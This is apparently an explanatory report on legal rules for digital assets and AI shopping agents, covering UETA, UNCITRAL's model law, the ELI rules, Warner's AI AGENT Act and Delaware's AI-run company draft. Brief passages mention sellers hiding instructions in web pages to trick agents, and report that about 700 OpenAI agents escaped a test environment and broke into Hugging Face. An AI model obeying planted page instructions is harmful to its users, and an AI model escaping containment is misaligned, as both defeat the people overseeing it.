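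The texts also had different backers. The uniform act relied on commissioners and ULC staff, while technology companies and their trade associations already had lobbyists in most state capitals. Those lobbyists could give a sponsor the text, witnesses and the example of Virginia in one visit. Some state AI bills later spread through templates in a similar way.

The Washington text was also easy to adjust. Legislators who wanted a stronger or weaker law could change the size of business covered, the time a company had to correct a violation, or the list of rights, and still use the same definitions. Iowa left out the right to correct errors, and Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data. The resulting laws are similar enough that companies can handle them with one compliance programme and local exceptions. Kobayashi and Ribstein had argued that states could reach workable uniformity by copying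 each other, and here the states did so without the ULC. Copying did not ensure the best rule for consumers, because the companies that would have to obey the template were promoting it.

The ULC's privacy act had critics on both sides and no organised group that wanted it, so it might have failed even without a rival. The case is therefore not a clean test of how rival texts affect uniform acts. Virginia's law did, however, remove the reason to try to repair the ULC's act. Opponents of the 2014 act on dead people's accounts had bargained for a revision, whereas critics of the privacy act could point legislators to Virginia's law.

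### Digital assets and the fear of a digital dollar

In 2022, the ULC and the ALI approved a large set of amendments that updated the UCC for several new technologies. The main addition was Article 12, which covers what the text calls controllable electronic records. These include bitcoin, non-fungible tokens (unique digital items recorded on a blockchain) and some electronic promises to pay. According to a Minnesota House of Representatives summary, the drafters defined the category by function so that it can include assets that do not use a blockchain.

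A record qualifies if someone can control it. Control stands in for possession, as it does in UNCITRAL's 2017 law. According to CryptoSlate's *UCC Article 12 Controllable Electronic Records Amendments* (2026), the holder must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record, must be the only one able to prevent others from doing so and to transfer control, and must be able to show that they hold these powers. In practice, the person with the private key to a bitcoin usually has control of it.

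An example shows why lenders and buyers wanted the rules. Omar borrows from a bank, which takes a security interest in everything he owns (a right to seize it if he doesn't repay) and records its claim in a public register. Omar then sells a bitcoin to Lena.

1. Under the older UCC, the bank's claim would generally follow the bitcoin, and Lena could lose it to a lender she had never heard of.
2. Under Article 12, Lena takes it free of the bank's claim if she obtained control, gave value, acted in good faith and had no notice of the claim. The bank's entry in the register does not count as notice.
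3. If Omar borrows again and the second lender takes control of a bitcoin as security, that lender ranks ahead of the bank, although the bank registered first.

The protection covers only the record. If Lena buys a token that represents a painting, Article 12 does not settle who owns the painting. It also does not license anyone, decide whether an asset is a security, or determine how to tax it. Most of Article 12 is therefore enabling, and the South Dakota Legislature was told on that basis that the amendments would bring legal certainty for digital transactions and cheaper credit.

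The controversy came from another part of the package, the definition of money. The UCC had defined money as a medium of exchange that a government has authorised or adopted. When El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, lawyers wondered whether bitcoin had become money under American commercial law. That would have been a problem for anyone lending against bitcoin, because a lender could secure a claim to money only by physically possessing it. The amendments excluded from the definition any electronic medium of exchange that existed before a government adopted it, and added rules for electronic money that a government issues itself.

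Critics read the two changes together to mean that bitcoin would not be money but a central bank digital currency (an electronic form of a country's currency issued by its central bank) would be. Opponents of such a currency feared that the federal government could use it to watch or restrict people's spending. In March 2023 Governor Kristi Noem of South Dakota vetoed the state's bill, arguing that it would disadvantage cryptocurrencies and make it easier to introduce a federal digital currency. The veto stood, and two months later Florida changed its own UCC so that a central bank digital currency would not count as money there.

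The drafters had several answers. Slides on the Maine Legislature's website explain that electronic money already existed in 11 countries, none of them a major economy, and that the UCC takes no position on federal law. A state commercial code cannot create or prevent a national currency. It can only set rules for trading it or borrowing against it. Excluding bitcoin from the definition of "money" also helped its owners, because Article 12 gave them a workable way to use it as collateral.

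These answers are right about the legal effect, but they did not fully address the political objection. The definition did treat a government's digital currency differently from bitcoin, and a legislator who opposed a government digital currency on principle might not want to write rules that anticipated one. Opponents of UCITA had argued about what its clauses would do to them, whereas the argument over the amendments was mostly about a federal policy that they neither adopted nor needed.

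Legislators could also give the critics what they wanted without losing much, because the rest of Article 12 works without the electronic money rules. According to the Maine slides, 11 states had enacted the amendments at the time and five had deleted those rules. Because the United States has no digital dollar, the rules would matter mainly to someone lending against a foreign government's electronic currency. A January 2025 executive order barred federal agencies from establishing a digital dollar, but the amendments had already recovered by then. Kane Russell Coleman Logan's *Whoa, We're Half-Way There* (2024) counted 25 states that had enacted them by October 2024.

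New York's governor signed the state's version of the 2022 UCC amendments on 5 December 2025 (Martinez, *New York adopts 2022 UCC amendments*, 2025). Published counts of enacting jurisdictions differ slightly. Morgan Lewis counts New York, 32 other states and the District of Columbia (*New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets*, 2025). Martinez calls New York the 33rd jurisdiction, and Carter Ledyard counts one more state than Morgan Lewis (*Enactment of the Digital Assets Amendments*, 2026). Florida has also enacted the amendments.

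About 33 states had acted within three years and five months of the ULC's approval, compared with about 40 for UETA in the same time. Part of the momentum presumably came from the UCC, because legislators who accept the code have an ongoing reason to keep it in line with their neighbours' versions, and the banks and law firms that use it expect them to.

The newer enactments differ. Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026) reports that New York adopted the amendments in modified form and lets its consumer protection statutes override them. Companies elsewhere often choose New York law for large financial contracts, so the state's version matters beyond its borders. The amendments took effect there on 3 June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026), and from June 2027 they will also govern earlier transactions.

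## Contract rules for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, such as finding a product, comparing prices and paying for it. When an agent buys something, the law has to settle who owes the money. In the United States, the main statute on this is still the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. In 2025 the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules for consumers who use AI agents. All three treat an agent's order as its user's own by default, and they differ mainly in what the user can do when the agent gets the order wrong.

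Suppose Ines asks her agent to order 10 folding chairs for a family party, at $20 each. The agent orders 100, the shop's computer accepts, and Ines is charged $2,000 instead of $200. If she has to keep the chairs and can resell the extra 90 for $8 each, she recovers $720 of the extra $1,800 and loses $1,080. Taking back the extra chairs might cost the shop $150 in shipping and restocking, so many shops would agree to a return. The law matters when the shop refuses, or when the goods cannot be returned, as with concert tickets or fresh food.

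### The order under the 1999 act

Under UETA, two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed. The drafters regarded a program as the tool of whoever uses it, so the order for 100 chairs is Ines's, and she is bound by it unless she can get it cancelled.

The act's right to cancel will not help Ines, because it covers a mistake that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's program, and here her own program made the mistake. If she had typed 100 on the shop's website herself, with no opportunity to correct it, she could have cancelled. The drafters wrote this protection for shoppers who typed their own orders, so she loses it by handing the purchase to an agent.

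A second rule applies if the two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the shop had promised to ask for confirmation of any order above $500 and its system skipped that step. Ines could then avoid the order if she had followed the procedure herself. Regular trading partners often have such agreements, but few shoppers have one with a furniture shop.

Ines's remaining option is the general law of mistake. American courts usually release someone from a contract made by a one-sided mistake only if the other party knew of the mistake, had reason to know of it or helped cause it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, they may refuse if the mistaken party had taken on the risk. A shop could argue that Ines took on the risk when she let a program she could not predict spend her money, and the act gives courts no guidance on that argument. In the ordinary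 case, where the shop receives a plausible order from a customer it does not know, Ines bears the loss.

### UNCITRAL's model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting grew out of a Czech proposal in 2018 to monitor the law on AI and on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a contract automatically. A working group spent three sessions on it in 2022 and 2023, and UNCITRAL adopted its ten articles by consensus on 11 July 2024. No country is known to have enacted it, but UNCITRAL's overview of September 2026 has no column for the law, so it might not show a recent enactment.

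The law applies to any "automated system", defined as a computer system capable of acting "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", a system can qualify even if a person happens to supervise it, so an agent that pauses to ask Ines for approval still counts. The system may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic, with output that varies within a range of probabilities. Ines's agent is non-deterministic, because the same request made twice might lead it to different shops or quantities.

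According to the guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, the drafters did not call systems "autonomous" or refer to their "decisions" because either word might imply that a machine has a will of its own. They also left out "artificial intelligence" so that the law covers a vending program and a language model on the same terms.

Article 5 bars anyone from denying a contract validity or enforceability solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 6 extends similar protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing information, such as a market price. A court can still refuse to enforce the contract on any other ground, including consumer law. Under article 10, a company cannot excuse a breach of the law merely by blaming its software.

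Article 7 determines who is responsible for the order as their own act. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure governs. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The order for 100 chairs is therefore attributed to Ines under this text too.

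It can be unclear who the user is when a software company runs the agent on its own servers and Ines only types requests. The guide's test is who has the strongest link to the action, and the relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The company controls a good deal, but Ines set the task and would receive the chairs, so the order is probably hers. If she had been talking to the shop's own sales assistant, and it had changed ten chairs to 100, the factors would point to the shop.

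Neither Article 7 nor any other part of the law covers what the software company owes Ines. UNCITRAL's guide leaves claims about a system's design or operation to other rules. It also separates attribution from liability, since deciding that an order was Ines's is only a step towards deciding who finally pays.

### What the delegates disputed and dropped

UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024), the record of that year's session, shows that delegates repeatedly chose the narrower wording. One proposal would have put the "strongest link" test in article 7. Opponents objected that this was a novel legal concept, and the phrase went into the guide instead. Another proposal would have attributed an action to the person "on whose behalf the system is used", which would have suited AI agents well. Some delegates feared that this would create uncertainty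 about the law of agency, and the Commission left it out of the text.

The delegates deleted a draft article on state of mind. What a party knew or intended often matters in contract law, and the draft referred judges to how the system had been designed and operated. Critics objected that the article offered guidance rather than a rule, and that the parties would seldom have the information, especially when a third company ran the system. The Commission left the matter to the courts. This is a large omission for a dispute like Ines's, because the case may depend on what the shop knew, and a program also handled the shop's side of the sale.

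Earlier in the project, the working group considered two duties that it later dropped. The first would have required parties to disclose information about their systems. The drafters worried that special disclosure duties would create one contract law for machines and another for people, and they instead preserved any duties that exist elsewhere. The second would have required the operator to ensure that a system complied with the law. The drafters dropped it as their attention moved from operators to the contracting parties.

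Delegates argued hardest over the draft article on unexpected actions. Some wanted to delete it because they thought it unworkable and a threat to basic principles of contract law, and said that businesses already dealt with the problem in their agreements. Others saw it as a way to build confidence in automated trade. Still others wanted to move it to the guide. The delegates compromised by printing it as article 8 in square brackets, with a footnote offering it to states that want a specific rule.

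The brackets mean that two countries could both enact the model law faithfully and give Ines different answers.

### Article 8 and the order for 100

Under article 8, the shop cannot rely on the order if Ines could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. The test of Ines's expectations is objective, and the guide allows a court to consider information she had about how the system works. If everyone knows that agents sometimes misread quantities, a shop can argue that a reasonable user should expect a misread quantity. Delegates asked whether the article should depend on what a party could "foresee", or require a significant departure from what it expected, but the final text includes neither test. The guide does record a narrower understanding, which Ines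 would satisfy, that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or wanted fundamentally different terms, had it known.

The shop's knowledge is the bigger obstacle. Article 8 drew on the dissent in a Singapore case, *B2C2 v Quoine*. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused it to fill orders from B2C2's trading program at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020 the majority of the Court of Appeal rejected the defence of mistake, looking at what B2C2's programmer had known and thought when writing the program, well before the trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

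If a court takes the majority's approach to the chairs, Ines loses, because whoever programmed the shop's checkout knew nothing about her party. If it asks what a sensible shopkeeper would have thought on seeing the order, the outcome depends on the details. A customer who has bought ten chairs every spring and now wants 100 delivered to a small flat has probably made a mistake, but a new customer who orders 100 may be opening a restaurant. If the agent had ordered 10,000, almost any seller would have checked with her first. Article 8 therefore protects users best against absurd errors, which shops tend to notice anyway, and gives them little protection against plausible ones.

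A seller can also exclude article 8 in its terms, unless consumer law forbids it. If Ines does succeed under the article, the shop cannot rely on any part of the order, so she may end up with no contract for the ten chairs she wanted. The article covers interference by outsiders, such as a web page with hidden text that tricks the agent into buying more, but Ines still has to pay for the extra chairs unless the shop knew or should have known about the trick.

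### The European rules for consumers

Members of the European Law Institute (ELI) adopted the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts on 15 April 2025 (ELI, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). A digital assistant here is an AI application that a person uses to buy or sell. Like the ULC, ELI has no power to legislate. Its project page, *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, lists observers from the European Commission, UNCITRAL, the consumer organisation BEUC and two retail trade associations, so the drafters were in contact with representatives of both consumers and sellers.

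The project began by asking whether existing EU consumer law could handle automated buying. Its 2023 interim report, the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, set out eight principles, the first of which attributes a digital assistant's actions to its user. Under this principle, Ines is treated as having ordered the 100 chairs in Europe too. The project took longer to work out the consequences of a surprising order. In a talk that November, *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2023) still described contract conclusion and unexpected decisions as the "big question" for the rules.

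Besides the contract between Ines and the shop, the final rules cover design requirements for assistants, the contract under which a company supplies one, and the supplier's liability to third parties. Their obligations vary with the size of the business. In the chairs example, the company that built an agent capable of turning 10 into 100 was best able to prevent the error, but UNCITRAL's text has no rule about that company. Under the ELI approach, Ines bears the loss at first but can claim against the supplier if the assistant did not meet the rules' requirements.

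An older EU rule also generally lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, except for goods such as fresh food and made-to-order items. If Ines lived in Lisbon, she could send the chairs back and would usually lose no more than the return postage. ELI's interim report examined, directive by directive, uncertainties such as whether her agent's purchases would qualify in every respect.

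The table compares the regimes, assuming that Ines and the shop had agreed on no special procedure.

| Regime | The shop had no reason to suspect a mistake | The shop should have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 act (United States) | Ines bears the loss | The shop probably does, under the general law of mistake |
| UNCITRAL text without article 8 | Ines, unless national law excuses her | Depends on national law of mistake |
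| UNCITRAL text with article 8 | Ines, unless national law excuses her | The shop, if Ines could not reasonably have expected the order |
| ELI consumer rules, alongside existing EU law | Ines at first, with the right to withdraw and a possible claim against the assistant's supplier | The same, plus any defence under national law |

Twigg-Flesner argues in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* that the ELI rules are also a template for British consumer law. He helped write them, so his recommendation is weak evidence that governments will adopt them. However, ELI's design rules address a cause of the loss that the other texts do not.

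### Instrument or agent

The program that bought the chairs is an agent in everyday speech, but in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The ALI's 2006 restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty instrument. Deborah DeMott, the Duke University law professor who was the restatement's reporter, takes the same view of AI agents.

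The alternative is to borrow rules from agency law, even though an AI system cannot be an agent in the full sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that a language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to an agency, but notes that the organisation deploying the model has configured it, given it credentials and held it out to the public. The same facts bind a principal when the agent is human.

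The choice of theory can change who pays for the chairs. A human assistant told to buy 10 chairs has no actual authority to buy 100. The order would bind Ines only if she had led the shop to believe that the assistant could place it, which lawyers call apparent authority. Otherwise, the shop's claim would be against the assistant, for wrongly implying that he was authorised. On the instrument theory, the order binds her whatever she told the machine.

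An AI system has no money and nobody can sue it, so under a borrowed agency rule the shop would not have the claim it has against a human assistant. The law would need to make someone else liable, most obviously the company that supplied the agent. The duty of loyalty raises the same problem. If a human assistant took a secret commission from the shop to place larger orders, Ines could sue for breach of duty. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues, an AI agent can't owe that duty, so the law has to place it on someone else, such as the deployer.

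Borrowing from agency law works better when the program belongs to the seller. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) suggests that apparent authority is an intuitive fit for such cases, since customers reasonably take a bot on a company's website to represent the company. The tribunal, however, relied on negligent misrepresentation and did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent. The instrument theory, which treats the chatbot as the company's tool, would have produced the same result.

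Agency law may also let an operator reduce its liability by not supervising its AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing the legal scholar Noam Kolt, says that a principal's liability for an agent's torts (wrongs such as negligence) depends on how much control the principal exercises. This objection has less force in contract, where Ines's order binds her under any of the statutory texts however little she supervised. It is still a reason to be careful with UNCITRAL's list of factors, which includes control over the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* would go further and let an agent transact only if it is registered to a responsible person, so that no seller would deal with an agent whose owner has died, dissolved or hidden.

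Others think UETA's 1999 rules already suffice. Their case is strong on whether a contract exists. Nearly every American state has a statute that recognises contracts between programs, and UETA's drafters foresaw programs that learn and expected courts to adapt. UNCITRAL's drafters also assumed that existing contract law could handle automated contracts, and many of the delegates who opposed article 8 relied on that assumption. The case is weaker on mistakes. UETA's right to cancel covers only an individual's own error, and its rule on error-catching procedures helps only parties who have agreed to use such a procedure. Otherwise, American courts have to extend a doctrine based on what people knew to sales made without any human knowledge.

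Part of the dispute would disappear if sellers could see what an agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that each agent carry a verifiable record of who delegated a task to it and within what limits. If Ines's record authorised up to 10 chairs and $250, the shop's system would check it and refuse an order for 100. If the shop ignored the record, Ines would have a good argument under every theory. The agent had no authority to place the order, the shop should have known that, and UETA's rule on error-catching procedures would apply if both sides had agreed to use the check. But if Ines had set looser limits, such as "party furniture, up to $3,000", the record would have shown the mistaken order as authorised.

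### Agreeing on the rules by contract

Companies that deal with each other regularly can agree on contract rules without waiting for a statute. Operators of automated trading platforms already write rules for reversing erroneous trades. The European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL are now drafting standard clauses for business contracts, in a project that runs from December 2025 to March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). ELI has not yet approved the latest public draft, from May 2026. In that draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time because lawmakers plausibly have more urgent priorities.

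The clauses are meant for framework agreements between trading partners and for online marketplace terms. Suppose Ines runs a café and buys from a wholesaler under a framework agreement that caps each order at 20 chairs and treats anything above the cap as an "unexpected outcome". The draft attributes her agent's orders to her and offers four ways to deal with its order for 100 chairs.

| Option | Effect on the order for 100 chairs |
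|---|---|
| A | It does not bind Ines |
| B | Ines may object promptly if she could not reasonably have expected it, and the parties then decide together whether to release her |
| C | It does not bind her and she must promptly say so, but she may choose to accept it |
| D | It does not bind her if she promptly rejects it; otherwise it does |

Options A, C and D apply whether or not the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake, so they can move the loss to an innocent seller, which article 8 never does. The clauses are presented as a reflection of the model law, but on this point a buyer's lawyer would much prefer the clauses. Option B gives Ines little more than a right to ask. Option C also lets her benefit from a price change at the wholesaler's expense, because she can keep all 100 chairs if their price rises before she has to give notice.

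Other clauses shift risk back towards the user. Ines must warrant that she has set her agent's limits to match the agreement. If she left out the cap of 20, she might not be bound by the order but still owe damages for breaching that warranty. The parties can also list which agents are acceptable. One version of the clause on unlisted agents makes the user bear every consequence, compensate the other party for its losses and give up the defence that an outcome was unexpected.

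Contracts have acknowledged limits. Parties cannot make a contract valid by agreeing that it is. They can only promise not to challenge it on the ground that no human reviewed it. The terms bind only the parties, so they cannot determine the legal position of the company that supplied the agent. Consumer versions would have to satisfy the rules on unfair terms.

They also depend on an existing relationship between the parties. An agent searching the whole internet for cheap chairs will often buy from a shop its user has never dealt with and has no framework agreement with. Private protocols are meant to fill this gap by sending legal terms along with the transaction. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, introduced its Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. The AAA charges fees for the cases it handles, so it has a commercial interest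 in agents' contracts naming a forum for disputes.

Two parties who have both accepted a protocol of this kind can use it to settle which terms apply, which law governs, whose order it is when an agent buys something, and who hears a dispute. Existing law already supports much of this. American courts enforce arbitration agreements under a 1925 federal statute, and most countries enforce each other's arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958. In a country that enacted UNCITRAL's model law, a procedure for attribution that the parties agreed on would replace the statute's own rule.

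If Ines's agent accepted the protocol but she did not, the protocol binds her only if the agent's acceptance counts as hers, which she wants to dispute. American courts ordinarily decide for themselves whether an agreement to arbitrate was ever formed, so she could take that question to a judge before any arbitrator heard the dispute over the chairs. She would have a harder time if she had accepted the protocol herself when she set up the agent. In Europe, consumer law might protect her even then, because an EU directive lists some compulsory arbitration clauses among terms that courts may find unfair.

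## Bills on AI agents and the contest over who legislates, 2025 to 2026

Contract law can settle whether Ines has to pay for the 100 chairs her agent ordered. Outside the European rules for consumers, it does little to settle what the agent's supplier owes her. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a federal law that would require consumer agents to register and act loyally towards their users. The same month, a Delaware committee proposed a draft law that would let an AI agent run a company. Neither is law, and legislators will consider both during a wider dispute over whether the states or Congress should regulate AI.

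### Warner's registry of trusted agents

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that 23% of Americans had used AI to buy something within 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. Senator Mark Warner published his AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and asked for comments. Without clear rules, large platforms could shut out rival agents or steer users towards their own products, according to his office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026).

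Suppose Ines wants her own agent, not the retailer's assistant, to shop for her on a large retail site. Under the draft, Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), this would happen:

1. Ines authorises the agent and sets the limits of what it may do. She can withdraw her permission later.
2. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC may accept the provider's own statement that it complies, but the FTC or an independent certification body must evaluate the registration within 180 days.
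3. If the site has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, its operator must give the agent access on the same terms as Ines.
4. The operator may set security standards and charge fees in proportion to its costs. It must report to the FTC each time it turns an agent away under those standards, and the provider may appeal.

The agent must also keep Ines's data safe, use it only for her task, record what it does in real time and act with the care of a prudent person. It may not profit at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. She cannot waive these duties, even by agreeing to the provider's terms. An agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office.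 The platforms' own assistants would have the same duties. If Amazon's customers chose to shop through Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served their interests and not the company's, as Goodman explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026).

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, traces both halves of the bill to earlier ideas. The right of access resembles the European Union's Digital Markets Act and a social media bill that Warner first introduced in 2019. The duty of loyalty comes from the scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries" with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. Congress enacted neither Warner's earlier bill nor the fiduciary proposal.

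The order for 100 chairs would break the draft's rules, because Ines had asked for ten. The FTC could fine the provider, counting each affected user as a separate violation, and could ask a court to order refunds. Ines could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue. She might still owe the shop for the chairs. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill does not settle when an agent legally binds its user or who bears the loss from an agent's error. The draft leaves harm from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake" to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals later.

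The draft also leaves unclear when the provider would be responsible for a single bad order. It places the duties on the agent, a program that cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents counts as the provider's own violation. But another clause lets the FTC remove a provider from the register if one of its agents "has violated" the duties, and that clause does not mention a pattern. Ines's provider might therefore lose its registration over the chairs without owing a fine.

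Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, within a larger package on AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor. His office published statements from environmental groups, universities and policy institutes supporting three other bills in the package, but none supporting this one.

Much of the published criticism concerns whether the duties are workable. Goodman supports the aim but notes that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did. When an agent buys the wrong thing, it can be hard to tell whether it misread its user's wishes or favoured its maker. The draft gives the federal standards institute, NIST, 180 days to identify or develop standards for auditable records, among other things. Goodman also doubts that the FTC would run the register independently, since the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter*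 (2026) upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies.

Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises companies, raises the concerns that platforms and agent suppliers are likely to press. Providers could not use their customers' data for advertising, so they might have to charge subscriptions. Sellers would try to influence agents instead of people, and some would hide instructions in their pages to trick the agents. Opening platforms to outside agents could also give attackers more ways in.

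When he introduced the bill, Warner cited a cyberattack from that month, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack helped make the case for regulating AI, but the bill would not have covered it, because OpenAI was testing these agents and the bill applies to agents that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

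### Delaware's company run by an AI agent

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, told a commission meeting in June 2026 that a new kind of company could be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site.

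The project began with a 2025 resolution of the state legislature, which led the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) to set up a subcommittee on a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state relaxes some rules for supervised tests. The commission was to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News, but the published draft is dated 2 June. The draft's principal author is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger. In July Patibanda-Sanchez argued for the proposal with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which builds AI agents for legal and compliance work (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the rules for companies that take part. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the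 programme and Nay's firm is building it.

Under the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an "artificial intelligence company" has one owner, either a person or a Delaware business, and an AI agent manages it day to day. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It may do any lawful business except banking. The owner must keep the company adequately capitalised, meaning it can pay its debts as they fall due, has enough capital for its line of business, and holds assets and cash above levels that depend on a minimum the Secretary of State sets.

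If the minimum is $50,000, a company with $30,000 in debts and $90,000 in assets, including $55,000 in cash, meets the numerical tests, because its assets exceed the $80,000 total of its debts and the minimum, and its cash exceeds $50,000. If its agent makes a mistake that costs a customer $500,000, the customer can claim against the company's assets but normally not against the owner's. The owner loses this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by letting it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose. Ordinary law might treat the agent as the owner's instrument and make the owner responsible. The draft rules out liability on that basis alone, provided the company was adequately capitalised when the mistake happened.

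Another clause may undo this protection. The owner must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that obligation. A company that suddenly owes $500,000 is no longer adequately capitalised, so, if the clause is read literally, the customer could make the owner fund the whole debt. But the liability clause excludes personal liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile the two. According to Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether owners would get the protection they expect. Jenkins objects to protecting them at all, and asks why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

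Ines could not buy chairs for her party from one of these companies, because the draft allows them to deal only with "counterparties", a term that excludes individuals. Her café could buy them if it were incorporated. The company would first have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test, that its owner had a liability shield and that Delaware did not endorse it. If the café went ahead, it would accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only court for any dispute, wherever the café was. Out-of-state customers objected to similar clauses under the uniform software licensing act (UCITA), though the customers here would all be businesses.

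The draft also addresses how to determine what a party knew when only a program was involved, a question that UNCITRAL's delegates left to the courts. It presumes that the company knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Suppose the café had bought ten chairs every spring and its agent ordered 100 this time. If the seller's agent had the earlier orders on file, the café could argue that the seller should have noticed the mistake.

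A committee would decide who may take part in the programme. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, or their deputies. Four legislators would sit on it without a vote. Applicants could ask for exemptions from state rules other than criminal and consumer protection law, but the agency that enforces a rule could veto the request. Each test would last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery.

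Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will run businesses whatever legislators do, and that unless the United States gives them a supervised way to do so, the activity will move offshore, out of reach of any court. A company with money and a registered address does give an injured customer someone to sue, but that justifies requiring capital and disclosure more than it justifies protecting the owner from liability. Zeberkiewicz compares the protection to that of an ordinary limited liability company. Nay had argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that existing laws in several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. If that is right, some owners could have the protection without the supervision. The exemptions could also attract applicants, but two members of Delaware's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which rules applicants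 would want to escape.

Spotlight Delaware could not determine whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the law. In April, the investor Mark Cuban had called for a state to let people form companies with AI agents, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!". But Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier told the commission that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", according to Government Technology. Another Delaware law, in force since 23 April 2026, bars AI agents from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to Morrison Foerster.

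Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, says the legislature will not consider the company bill until 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Which state texts travelled

Most state AI statutes do not deal specifically with agents. Legislators have often drafted these statutes by adapting one another's bills, as they did with privacy laws. Colorado passed the first broad AI statute in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The text was closely related to a bill by Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, who led a group of legislators from many states working on AI.

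Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the act with reservations and urged the legislature to revise it. In an August 2025 special session, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it. Other states took up the same ideas but weakened or rejected them.

| Text | Origin | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
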